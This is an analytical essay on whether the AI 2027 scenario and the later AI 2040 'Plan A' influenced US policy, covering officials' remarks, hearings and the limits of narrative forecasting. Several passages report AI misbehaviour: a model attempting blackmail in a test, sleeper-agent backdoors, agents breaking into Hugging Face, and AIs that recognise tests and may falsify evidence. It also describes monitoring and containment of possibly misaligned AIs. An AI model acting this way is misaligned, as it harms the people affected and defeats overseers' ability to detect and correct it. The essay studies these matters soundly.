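Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, asked Kokotajlo on 15 May which fears would make governments keep saying yes to superintelligence. Kokotajlo told him to imagine being president and worrying about China. The AIs present impressive research showing that they can transform the economy in one year if he cuts the red tape, or in ten if he doesn't. If America kept its superintelligence locked up and China didn't, Kokotajlo said, China would have complete technological dominance after about a year. It would sell all the best products, its drones would defeat the American air force, and it might be able to shoot down American nuclear missiles. He added that this course would be quite bad for humanity.

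Four days later, Douthat interviewed Vance in Rome, where Vance had just led the American delegation to Pope Leo XIV's inaugural mass. In *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*, Douthat (2025) spent most of an hour on religion, immigration and trade before he came to AI. He called Vance a point person for the administration on the subject and asked how likely AI was to cause an economic revolution during Trump's term. He also asked about the downsides, saying that his previous guest had been prophesying doom but that he wanted to hear about culture more than the apocalypse.

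Vance answered the economic question with the example of bank tellers. He said people in the 1970s expected cash machines to put tellers out of work, but there are more tellers today, doing more productive jobs. He thought truck drivers might likewise get more sleep and better pay. When Douthat remarked that this implied slower change than others were predicting, Vance agreed.

Vance was more worried about AI's effects outside the economy. Young people were dating less, and he feared that millions of teenagers would prefer chatbots to human company. He also thought that cybersecurity might soon disappear, leaving no bank account safe, and that AI might disrupt communications in space. Then he said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," though he hadn't listened to the podcast. Douthat told Vance he had got the gist, then changed the subject.

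Vance said nothing more about "the paper". It was almost certainly AI 2027, since that was the subject of the earlier episode, but he didn't say how much of it he had read or whether he agreed with any of it. His fear of hacking fits the scenario, though many people who have never read it share that fear. He did not mention AI systems that deceive their developers, which is the scenario's main warning. His answer about jobs suggests he wasn't persuaded that AI would advance as fast as it does in the scenario, where it outperforms the best programmers within two years and does most other jobs soon afterwards.

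The policy newsletter Slow Boring criticised that answer in *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*. It pointed out that the number of bank tellers peaked in 2007 and has since fallen by about half, and that the economic promise of self-driving trucks is that nobody has to pay a driver. But it gave Vance credit for engaging with AI in a way that Trump and most Democrats did not.

Douthat's last question on AI was whether the American government could pause if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. He said he didn't mean "the ultimate Skynet scenario", and he brought up the arms race himself. Vance said that he didn't know, and that if America paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". He then said the American government was "not equipped to provide moral leadership" on the changes ahead, and that he hoped the new Pope would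 provide it.

Some later summaries report that Vance used the scenario's warnings in conversations about international coordination on AI, but the interview doesn't support this. He had expressed doubt that coordination with China would work, and the only foreign leader he wanted to involve was the Pope.

### Was that a success?

SE Gyges, the blogger who argued that readers take AI 2027 as a warning about China, considers the interview proof of failure. The White House's main official on AI had read the story, and when asked about a pause, he thought of how it might help China. Gyges concludes that if AI 2027 was meant to make him take a pause seriously, it failed completely.

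A commenter on LessWrong read Vance's answer about a pause more charitably. American officials have treated every new technology as a contest with China for over a decade, the commenter argued, so the normal answer would have been a flat no. Vance instead said he didn't know, and the commenter found his reason sensible, since a pause is much less attractive if China ignores it. The commenter thought that getting a vice president to treat a pause as conceivable was an immense success for a single piece of writing. The reply was that once officials see a choice between pausing and beating China, they will choose beating China every time.

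Both sides read too much into the exchange. Douthat proposed the pause, so neither Vance nor AI 2027 deserves credit for the idea. Douthat also mentioned the arms race before Vance did, which weakens SE Gyges's case that AI 2027 made Vance think of China. The only remaining evidence is Vance's "I don't know", which a politician may say about any hypothetical question.

A better test is to compare what Vance said before and after he read it. GZERO Media's *Vance offers AI contradictions*, from before he took office, reports that he wanted less regulation of AI and regarded tech companies' talk of existential risk as a lobbying tactic to get friendlier rules. In that article, the analyst Jon Lieber expected Vance to be fairly hostile to policies that sped up disruptive technologies, but thought few measures to restrain them would follow, possibly including restrictions for minors. Lieber's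 description fits the interview in Rome well, including the worry about teenagers, and he gave it before AI 2027 was published.

At an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vance compared AI to the sword of Lafayette, a French hero of the American Revolution. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but wonderful tools for liberty in the right ones. His answer in May about the pause expressed the same idea, since the danger he described was AI in Chinese hands. AI 2027 warns of a different danger, that a superintelligence may be beyond anyone's control.

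*JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reports that 16 months later, when several AI companies had just asked the government to regulate them, Vance told reporters that their request felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". This is close to his earlier complaint about lobbying. Two weeks later, according to *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (IANS, 2026), he said many Americans imagine AI taking over the nuclear weapons and sending out killer robots, and "that's just not gonna happen". He considered hacking the most obvious danger so far.

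In Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026), Vance objects to some uses of AI and to treating it as a person, in a tone unlike the rest of the administration's. But he already had these cultural worries in Rome, and he sounded more dismissive in 2026 than in 2025 of the idea that people could lose control of AI. He also speaks for the administration, so he may privately believe something else. If he does, reading AI 2027 still had no effect that outsiders can see.

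Douthat's experience may be more typical of busy readers. He told Kokotajlo he had read the report quickly when it came out and spent about two hours thinking dark thoughts. Then he put it aside, because he had children to look after and a job that required him to care about tariffs and the next pope.

### What members of Congress cited

On 25 June 2025, less than three months after AI 2027 came out, the House committee on competition with China held a hearing titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The forecaster Peter Wildeford called it the most serious discussion of AGI in the history of Congress. The hearing might be a good place to start looking for the scenario's influence, because it took place soon after publication and members talked about rogue AI at length.

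But the best-known remarks drew on sources other than AI 2027. In the transcript from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, plays a clip from the 1999 film The Matrix to show what an AI army beyond human control would look like. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Mowshowitz's account of the hearing, says the Republican Neal Dunn asked about two research papers. One was Anthropic's report that its model Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer in a test. The other was about "sleeper agents", AI systems that behave normally for months before they turn harmful. Both members may also have read AI 2027, but the sources they cited are enough to explain their remarks.

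Elsewhere in government the evidence is indirect. In a September 2026 survey, dozens of current and former officials put the chance that humans lose control of AI at 10% or more (DiMolfetta, 2026). Nearly half of the respondents work or have worked in the Defense Department. AI 2027 was meant to spread this kind of belief, but the survey can't show where the belief came from, and without an earlier survey nobody knows whether it has become more common. Foreign officials who have cited the scenario are even harder to find.

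### Four hours in April 2027

The exercises reached people in government more directly than the website could. Congressional staffers have taken part, and the group says hundreds of people had played before AI 2027 came out. Members of Congress often rely on staff for technical advice, so a few convinced staffers could matter more than thousands of other readers.

Each four-hour game starts in April 2027 of the story, when the US has a superhuman AI coder and China has a stolen copy. The AI Futures Project thinks governments are unlikely to intervene much before that point and will consider extreme moves after it. Most games continue until somebody has built superintelligence. Every game includes cyberattacks, and the AIs turn out loyal in some games and misaligned in others. Anyone can fill in a form to run a game or have the group run one.

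The group reports that many participants found the exercise helpful for thinking about how AGI might go. Players who wrote about one session mostly discussed strategy. In part of that game, a single AI that the public couldn't use ran on nearly half the world's computing power. In another part, the public had access to the best models, but this made little difference to the outcome. One player thought China had been too timid and wanted to play again to see whether China could do better by pushing early for a deal.

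Such comments suggest that the game makes people think hard about what each side would want, but they don't show that it changes what players believe. A player who finds the game helpful may have learned to reason about a superhuman coder without becoming more convinced that one will exist in 2027. The game can't test that premise because the organisers set it before play begins, along with the theft and the close race with China. A staffer could leave with a vivid sense of how hard it is to stop such a race without having to consider whether it would start.

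RAND, a research institute that has advised the American government since the 1940s, has also run exercises about AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which players formed a mock committee of the National Security Council. In the scenario, rogue AI agents had launched a global cyberattack, and the players had to work out what this meant for national security, discuss their options and recommend a response. They played only the American side, and the scenario was about an emergency more than a race. An official who has begun to think about AI agents that escape control is at least as likely to have got the idea from RAND as from AI 2027.

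### Does a story about a race encourage racing?

The objection to AI 2027's emphasis on China is that it could encourage officials to race, whatever the intent. AI 2027 says that superintelligence could arrive within a few years, that whoever has it will dominate the world, and that China is months behind. Officials who stop there have strong reason to hurry. The rest of the story is supposed to change their minds, because in the "race" ending America wins and the AI kills nearly everyone anyway. But they can accept the part about China, which they probably believed already, and reject the part about misalignment as science fiction. Vance seemed to do much the same in his comments of 2025 and 2026, treating China as the threat and Skynet as a fantasy.

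An official who accepts the whole scenario might still choose to race. Suppose he thinks whoever builds superintelligence has a 30% chance of keeping control of it. If America races and wins, there is a 30% chance of a future under American control. If America stops alone and China carries on, the 30% chance is of a future under Chinese control, and the chance of disaster is still 70%, so he would rather race. Now suppose a pause by both countries would give researchers time to raise the chance of control to 60%. He should prefer that to either of the other options, but only if he thinks China would really stop.

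Vance was right to ask whether China would pause too, and the scenario gives one answer. In its "race" ending, China offers large concessions for a pause and the US president turns them down, so the scenario is hardly an argument for racing. But the offer comes late in the plot, and a reader who remembers only the spies and the stolen model will miss it.

Kokotajlo and colleagues answer that AI 2027 recommends nothing, which clarifies their intent but doesn't determine how officials use it. A forecast of an arms race can make the race more likely if each side reads it as evidence about the other, and an accurate description of the pressure to race is also a good summary of the reasons for racing. Kokotajlo's hypothetical about the president, in his interview with Douthat, shows how easily such a description becomes an argument for racing.

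A stronger defence of AI 2027 is that the race was a common idea before it was published. Fortune (2025) described America and China as in an AI arms race in its report on the Paris summit, two months before AI 2027 came out. Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, told the committee at the June hearing that its members were probably numb to the countless headlines about America's AI race with China. He was grateful for those headlines because they had at least partly woken people up, but he argued that there were two races and that only the one for commercial dominance was well understood.

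Krishnamoorthi used a clip from The Matrix about machines that had broken free of human control, then warned that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI and that America must not let that happen. He turned a story about losing control of AI into a reason to build AGI first. The habit of treating such stories as a reason to race is older and more widespread than AI 2027. The scenario may have reinforced it in some readers, but nobody has measured how many.

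According to Lawfare, the authors now propose that America and China be very open with each other about their AI research, so that neither has to race out of fear of what the other is hiding.

### What the administration did

If the scenario had influenced policy, the most likely signs would be efforts to slow the race or to prepare for a loss of control. In July 2025, two months after Vance's interview, the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". The tone in Congress was similar. At a House hearing with the White House science director, the chairman asked Congress to help develop "a competitive vision for American leadership", according to Tech Policy Press' transcript, *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*.

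In September 2026, the administration faced something like the choice in AI 2027 about whether to slow AI development. On September 12, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote that people might lose control of AI and that companies should slow down. *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, lists his three proposals: independent oversight of how companies develop their models, industry-wide regulation, and a global agreement. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed with him.

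Trump did not change his position. He told reporters that America was ahead in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way, because whoever wins at AI wins. Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a “hoax”* (2026) reports that the next day he called the recent warnings a "hoax" and a "SICK conspiracy". He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) reports that he nevertheless insisted he wasn't playing down the risk.

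AI 2027 correctly predicted that a president would refuse to slow down because America was winning. It was wrong about the companies. In the story, OpenBrain's managers want to press on and only the safety team wants to stop, but in 2026 the heads of three competing companies publicly asked for restraint. The correct prediction is discouraging about the scenario's influence, because the vice president read its description of the mistake and the administration took the same position anyway.

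The White House did take some steps on safety. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that officials and companies were working on safety measures in secret, and that lawmakers were attacking the strategy as ad hoc. On 29 September, the White House announced an executive order and an accord with the industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vance used the announcement to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. He wanted to rely first on competition and existing product liability law, and to add rules only if those failed.

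Nothing public links either step to AI 2027, and officials had more recent reasons to act.

### What alarmed Washington in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The White House's secret work with the companies became public within weeks. Amodei's essay came out in September, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic the same month. Coxon, a researcher, warned that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade".

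Oliphant (2026), in *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*, describes a week that month when Washington seemed to panic over the danger of AI. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders jointly urged the government to slow the race. AI 2027 had been out for 17 months by then, so if it had been the main cause, the alarm should have come much sooner. The alarm came about two months after the break-in and within days of Amodei's essay.

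Some members of Congress were also worried about jobs. A group of House Democrats including Casar and Ramirez cited a recent incident and AI executives' own predictions of mass unemployment when they asked the Speaker to hold hearings on AI. At a private discussion among House members, Dave Min of California said he feared a revolution if Congress didn't start thinking ahead about what AI would do to people in their districts.

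AI 2027 might still have had an indirect effect. Staffers who had played the exercise may have understood sooner than others why a break-in by AI agents mattered, and people at the AI companies had read the story before their chief executives called for restraint. But Kokotajlo says that its ideas came from those companies, so Amodei and Altman didn't need AI 2027 to learn about the loss of control. To establish an indirect effect, someone would have to find officials or staffers who can say what they would have done without it.

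Douthat had foreseen much of this in May 2025, when he told Kokotajlo that people are very bad at regulating problems they haven't yet experienced, however many papers anyone writes about them. Kokotajlo agreed that people learn best from harsh experience, but he feared that with superintelligence the experience would come too late. He hoped that smaller failures would come first and serve as a warning. When Kokotajlo (2026) addressed a Senate subcommittee in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he used one such failure, the attack on Hugging Face, to explain his fears.

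## What changed when the group began to recommend policies?

The AI Futures Project first described a race to superintelligence and later campaigned against it. In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that the story was "not a recommendation or exhortation". By November 2026, the group was calling for an industry-wide pause, in the same post as its new forecast. Its policy work seems to have reached fewer people than the story did, and much of it depends on estimates that nobody can check the way they can check a predicted date.

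The group moved gradually towards recommending policies. The authors had hoped from the start that AI 2027 would get people talking about how to steer towards a good future. Later in 2025, their blog carried posts titled "What you can do about AI 2027" and "Early US policy priorities for AGI". On 9 July 2026, the group published AI 2040: Plan A, a second year-by-year story, in which the US and China agree to hold back superintelligence until 2040. In the announcement post, *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) say the story describes what they think should happen, not what will happen.

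Larsen, Dean, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote Plan A with Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. Larsen started the project and had the final say on its content, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a detailed guide from a Japanese consultancy. Alexander wrote some passages but chose not to be listed as an author, partly so that he could discuss the plan more freely, as he explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

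The group now also describes AI 2027 differently. In 2025, it presented the "slowdown" ending as the more hopeful one. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* says in its introduction that AI 2027 predicted either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, which makes both endings warnings.

### What the US and China agree

Plan A starts on much the same path as AI 2027, but a few years later. Without government action, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. Plan A uses that year because Larsen, when the writing began, gave roughly even odds that AI would automate AI research by then. In the story, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and in 2029 the new president proposes a joint slowdown to China. China accepts because it has the same fears about losing control and, since it is behind, an enforced tie would improve its position.

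Neither country trusts the other, so the deal regulates AI chips, which both can count. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them. Training a leading model takes a huge datacentre with a conspicuous power supply. In Hamamoto's account of the deal's first year, companies that have bought computing power equal to more than 10,000 H100s (a high-end Nvidia chip) have to declare it. Within a year, anyone with more than 0.001% of the world's total, or about 2,800 H100s, has to do the same. Each country sends inspectors to the other's datacentres. They can't trace about 1% of sales, but half of the missing chips turn up in datacentres that analysts find on satellite images. Both governments offer cash and amnesty for the rest.

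During the count, all new training stops. Companies can keep running the models they already have, and devices in the datacentres check that nobody is training a new one. Astral Codex Ten estimates that these devices would take one to two years to develop. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the first batch would cost several billion dollars, and the devices would add 0.1–1% to the price of each new datacentre.

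Research restarts in 2030, under rules that apply to most of the world. Companies have to publish almost everything about how they train their models, but they keep the weights and their customers' conversations private. Publication lets outsiders look for dangerous methods or hidden loyalties, and it lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The group wants them to catch up because it fears a world in which one or two companies control all the most capable AI.

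If the deal collapsed after several years of so much sharing, every country would have the best algorithms and perhaps 10 or 100 times as many chips as before, so the race would be even faster than the one the deal had stopped. The group wants AI to improve mainly through bigger training runs, because a government can switch off a datacentre but can't recall a published algorithm. It also wants each side to build its new datacentres where the other can destroy them without attacking the builder's homeland, with America building in Mongolia and China in Canada. The group calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

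### Why 2040?

From 2030 to 2035, both countries together raise the permitted level of AI until it matches top human experts in every field. They then hold it there for about five years and use these AIs to work out how to align a superintelligence. The AIs might be misaligned, so they work in sealed datacentres. The network connections are so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor everything they do.

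In 2040, the AIs are trustworthy enough that the countries let them take over some government functions and move carefully towards superintelligence. The pause could continue if the alignment problem remained unsolved. Alexander says the story moves to superintelligence so soon after the handover mainly "for narrative flow", and that he would wait until 2100 if the AIs advised it, so the year in the title is again less firm than it looks.

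The group also has reasons not to wait too long. Arms control agreements tend to break down, as New START and the nuclear deal with Iran did. Chips and algorithms keep improving, and once a university could train a dangerous AI on its own computers, inspectors would have too many places to search. A secret project could also eventually succeed. The scenario's covert Chinese project has computing power equal to about 500,000 H100s. The world had the equivalent of about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research, so the covert project would have about 1/200 of the open projects' computing power. The group estimates that it would need more than a decade to succeed.

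Even during this slowdown, life would change faster than it ever has. The economy roughly doubles every year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. A "citizen's dividend", funded by fees on chips and robots, supports everyone else. At launch, Alexander put the dividend at $25,000 per person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. When Hamamoto checked the figures in October, it started at $45,000 in 2032 and reached about $1 million in 2035.

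Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, doubted that the economy could grow by even 50% in a year outside "science fantasy". Pethokoukis also questioned whether people would put up with such a collapse in employment. The authors say they are unsure of the figures. A deal to inspect datacentres doesn't depend on them, but Alexander's view of the plan's political appeal does, because he expects the new wealth to win over people who would otherwise object to slowing down.

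### How likely, and how much better?

The authors compare Plan A with other ways the US could respond. Lifland's estimates of how each would turn out, and the odds that five of the authors give of its happening, are as follows:

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
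| B: sabotage China's AI and spend the lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company gives up part of its lead for safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B, C or D. The authors are less sure that it is better than Plan S, an indefinite halt. They recommend Plan A because they expect a halt to collapse within about a decade, with less safety research done in the meantime. When 80,000 Hours interviewed Kokotajlo in late July, the authors put the odds of something like Plan A at 5–20%. Lawfare mentions in its introduction to another interview that Kokotajlo had already changed his own estimate.

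Critics can fairly call a plan with such odds implausible. When Axios' *First look* (2026) raised this problem, Kokotajlo answered that it is still good to recommend what would work, "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen". The table supports a better defence. Suppose that campaigning raised the chance of Plan A from 5% to 10% and lowered the chance of Plan D by the same amount. The chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover would rise by 0.05 × (72 − 25), or about 2.4 percentage points, which is a lot for a small nonprofit.

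That calculation depends on the gap between the two plans, and the authors disagree about its size. Kokotajlo puts the chance of avoiding takeover in a race at only 10%, while Greenblatt puts it at 55%. No author's figure for Plan A is above 81%, so Greenblatt's gap is at most 26 points, and the same campaign would raise the chance of avoiding takeover by at most 1.3 points.

### Would Washington sign?

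The most damaging objection is Friedman's. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman accepts that inspectors could verify the deal but argues that the United States and China would still have to bargain over who ends up ahead. Plan A attracts China by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, the terms Washington is least likely to accept. Beijing would see a deal that protected America's lead as containment.

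The plan's own numbers support him. America had about five times as many advanced AI chips as China in 2024. Under Plan A, America gets 35% of computing power and China 20%, so the ratio falls to 1.75 to one. The group would answer that spreading AI widely is one of its aims and that a lead is worth little if nobody can control the result. A president who agreed with the group about the danger might accept this trade, but one who saw China as the danger would not.

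Alexander concedes that America is wise in the story because the authors wrote it that way. They tried to keep everyone else's behaviour realistic, so they worked hard on China's reasons to agree. But in 2026 America may have been harder to persuade than China. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), a commentary from a security policy institute in Geneva, quotes Trump saying in July that America's goal "must be to dominate the future". It also points out that rival powers have contained nuclear and cyber threats before. That makes some agreement on AI believable, though nuclear treaties didn't require either side to publish its weapons research.

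A reader who admired the plan's detail told Kokotajlo and colleagues that most politicians don't connect AI with China at all, and that a government frightened of AI companies would sooner take them over. He thought the plan should at least have listed its political assumptions. Séb Krier, who used to work for the UK government, had heard ideas like the plan's for nearly a decade. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes his recollection that a safety organisation told him in 2018 it would solve alignment and hand the solution to the UN. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied, in part, that American and Chinese regulators would jointly ban some dangerous research but would have to publish their evidence, so anyone could check whether a ban was justified.

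Other readers feared that publishing so much would eventually lead researchers to find, and openly share, an algorithm that could produce a superhuman AI on hardware too modest for inspectors to ever control. The group expects most big algorithmic advances to need a lot of computing power, and it thinks companies would search less hard for discoveries they couldn't keep secret. If it is wrong about the computing power, the deal would speed up the kind of progress it is least able to reverse.

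Several critics called chip tracking an "Orwellian dystopia", according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. This objection is weaker, because the rules would apply to companies with thousands of specialised chips, and America already restricts who can buy them. The blog Planned Obsolescence was more sympathetic and described Plan A as an arms control deal, an old and simple idea with many of the practical details worked out.

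Almost nobody has published a rival plan in that much detail. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, Larsen (2026) complains that other proposals stay abstract, which makes their contradictions harder to find. Larsen asks people to write competing scenarios. The group made a similar request after AI 2027, with disappointing results.

### A smaller audience

AI 2027 had almost one million early visitors. There is no comparable figure for Plan A, but there are some hints that its audience was smaller. Plan A's launch post had about 200 likes, according to AI Futures Project, and the group's December 2025 post about its new forecasting model had 188. Subscribers therefore responded about as much to a scenario the team had spent most of a year on as to a technical update. Likes on a blog measure its regular readers better than the general public, so they can't show how many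 people read the scenario itself.

Plan A got an exclusive preview in Axios and a nearly four-hour interview with 80,000 Hours. It was written mainly for American policymakers, who are few, so a small audience would not necessarily mean it had failed. A one-page summary for policymakers was added in September.

### From a treaty to rules at home

Less than a month after the launch, the group began to change the order of its advice. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggested in "How to pace the US frontier" that America might regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. They argued that slowing America would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and leaked algorithms. This partly answers Friedman, because Congress can pass a law without Beijing's consent, but it doesn't remove the fear that China would catch up.

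Hamamoto summarises their four tentative options:

- a temporary pause on making the most advanced models more capable, including models that companies use only internally
- minimum shares of computing power for outside customers (70%, for example) and for safety research that others can inspect (25%)
- a limit on which models may automate AI research, such as only those that finished training at least nine months earlier
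- a maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would enforce

On 30 September, Kokotajlo presented a simpler version in testimony to a Senate subcommittee led by the Republican Josh Hawley. In his published five-minute statement, he didn't mention AI 2027, Plan A or China. He warned that companies that automated their research would have swarms of AI agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. He also expected misalignment to become harder to detect, because AIs increasingly recognise when people are testing them and may become good enough at hacking to falsify the evidence.

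He recommended much more transparency. He said METR had been able to investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI, with six days on the premises. He also recommended moving computing power away from automating AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly spend about half of theirs on AI research and development, and he suggested something like 10%.

Greenblatt's formula for software progress gives a rough estimate of the effect. If experiments got a fifth of their present computing power and labour stayed the same, software would improve about half as fast (0.2^0.45 ≈ 0.48). The real slowdown could be larger because the AIs that do the research also run on these chips. Kokotajlo told the senators they could judge the companies' promises to slow down by checking whether the trend towards automated research bent downwards.

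Hawley's answer was to make it clear that AI companies are legally liable for the harm they cause, according to an Australian viewer of the two-hour hearing. Kokotajlo agreed that this was necessary but didn't think it was enough, because companies have so much to gain from reaching AGI first and penalties may come long after the harm. Another viewer was surprised by how many politicians were "saying the thing". That suggests the politicians were receptive, but it doesn't commit any of them to a bill.

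Six weeks later, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027 and called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They argued that companies were not on track to align such an AI, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. China could also probably steal the training method. The new date caused a problem for Plan A, in which the president doesn't propose a deal until 2029. If the forecast is right, America would need a domestic pause before there was time to negotiate anything like the scenario's treaty.

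### Does campaigning bias the forecasts?

People who expect a catastrophe will naturally campaign to prevent it, so their campaigning doesn't show that their forecasts are biased. But it could bias their later forecasts, because a group that has publicly demanded a pause has a reason to favour evidence that makes the pause look urgent. The November post is open to this suspicion because it was published quickly on the grounds of that urgency, though it also warned of possible modelling errors and asked for corrections.

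The group's record of revisions offers some reassurance about bias. The group moved its dates later in December 2025, after it had started to give policy advice, and has moved them earlier three times since. A fair coin tossed four times lands heads at least three times in 31% of cases, so the direction of the changes is almost no evidence either way. The reasons for the changes matter more. METR's report would have surprised a neutral forecaster too, but Mowshowitz thought the group had moved its dates too far, and a slight bias could be part of the reason for that disagreement.

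The group's public grading of AI 2027 is stronger evidence of good faith than its two confirmed bets. In February, the group preferred the least flattering of three possible scores for the forecast. The bets were for such small sums that they are unlikely to lead anyone to distort or correct a forecast.

Grading also works only for some of the claims. The group's dates now assume no government slowdown, so if its campaign succeeded, nobody could tell whether the dates had been right. The comparison between plans is even harder to test, because the world will follow only one of them. If Plan D ended well, Lifland could say that the 25% chance had come up. A campaigner would have most reason to skew these numbers, and outsiders can judge them only by the arguments behind them. It helps that the group publishes its disagreements, gives its own plan poor odds and admits that everyone might die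 even if the plan is followed. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even under Plan A.

Even before the group proposed any policies, City Journal accused it of marketing regulation. The opposite mistake, trusting Plan A because of the forecasts, may now be more common. Alexander introduces the plan by recalling Kokotajlo's "eerie accuracy" from 2021 to 2025. But the plan depends on what governments will do, and Kokotajlo earned that reputation mostly with technical predictions. The chapters of AI 2027 about governments have been among its least accurate.

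## Are narrative scenarios a sound way to inform policy?

Detailed stories are useful for finding weak points in a plan, but they are a poor way to judge how likely something is. Each added detail makes a story less probable, yet often makes readers more inclined to believe it. Before AI 2027, planners who used stories mostly dealt with this by writing several without predicting which would come true. AI 2027 presents one story as a prediction, which makes it easier to check but riskier to rely on.

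### From nuclear war to oil

In the late 1940s Herman Kahn, a defence analyst at RAND, began telling short stories about how hostile countries might use nuclear weapons. The management magazine strategy+business traces scenario planning to those stories. Kahn and his co-author Wiener later defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that draws attention to causes and decision points. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a paper about automating the method, still uses that definition.

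The oil company Shell made scenario planning famous. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), Pierre Wack, who had headed planning at Shell's French company, defined the practice there with his colleague Newland. They told plausible stories about how Shell's business environment might develop, and prediction was never really the purpose. Wack (1985) recalled in *Scenarios* that forecasts had worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s, but that errors had since become more frequent and sometimes enormous. He thought forecasts tend to fail when people most need them, just before a big change makes whole strategies obsolete. *Three decades of scenario planning in Shell* (2005) explains that Shell didn't expect better forecasters to solve the problem, because most forecasters assume that tomorrow will look much like today.

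Shell's preparation for the 1973 oil embargo is the best-known success of scenario planning, but it is weak evidence that the method works. In 1972 Shell's planners wrote several scenarios. In some of them the oil-producing countries restricted supply, and in another no crisis came and growth continued. When the embargo arrived, Shell's managers had already thought through a disruption, although the planners had written about producers' revenues and supply, not about a war. Nobody knows how Shell would have coped without the scenarios, and business magazines are less likely to cover companies whose scenarios didn't help them.

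According to Abdelwahed and colleagues, practitioners expect a scenario to be possible and internally consistent, to bear on the reader's decision, and to challenge the reader's expectations. The scenarios in a set also have to differ in structure rather than vary one base case, and planners don't rank them by likelihood.

AI 2027 does well on most of these points, but not on the last requirement for a set of scenarios. Its two endings separate so late that they share the fast takeoff, the close race with China and a misaligned Agent-4. An official who prepared for both would still be prepared for only one kind of future. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) warns that planners who work from a single scenario are more likely to anchor, basing all later estimates on the first one.

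Committing to one story has an advantage over Shell's use of several scenarios, because events can show that the story was wrong. A good set of scenarios is hard to test this way, since at least one will fit almost anything that happens. The AI Futures Project had committed to predictions for 2025, so it could grade them.

### Ten likely steps make an unlikely story

Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is

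0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

or about 11%. At 90% per step it would be 35%. When Marcus multiplied the steps of AI 2027 together, he had to assume that they were independent. This calculation doesn't, because each 80% already takes the earlier steps into account. A careful reader could agree with every step of such a story, and be right to, and still be wrong to expect the ending.

People find this hard to keep in mind. In 1983 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman published a series of experiments on what they called the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. For one experiment they went to a forecasting congress in Istanbul and questioned 115 participants. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations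 in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. They also tried other pairs of events, including one about a flood with 245 students. These were the average estimates (geometric means):

| Who estimated | Event alone | Event with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | Break in US–Soviet relations: 0.14% | Invasion of Poland and a break in relations: 0.47% |
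| Forecasters | 30% fall in US oil consumption: 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices and the same fall: 0.36% |
| Students | Flood in North America that drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | Earthquake in California that causes such a flood: 3.1% |

The second event in each row can't be more likely than the first, because it is one of the ways the first could happen. Yet the professionals judged the more detailed diplomatic crisis more than three times as likely.

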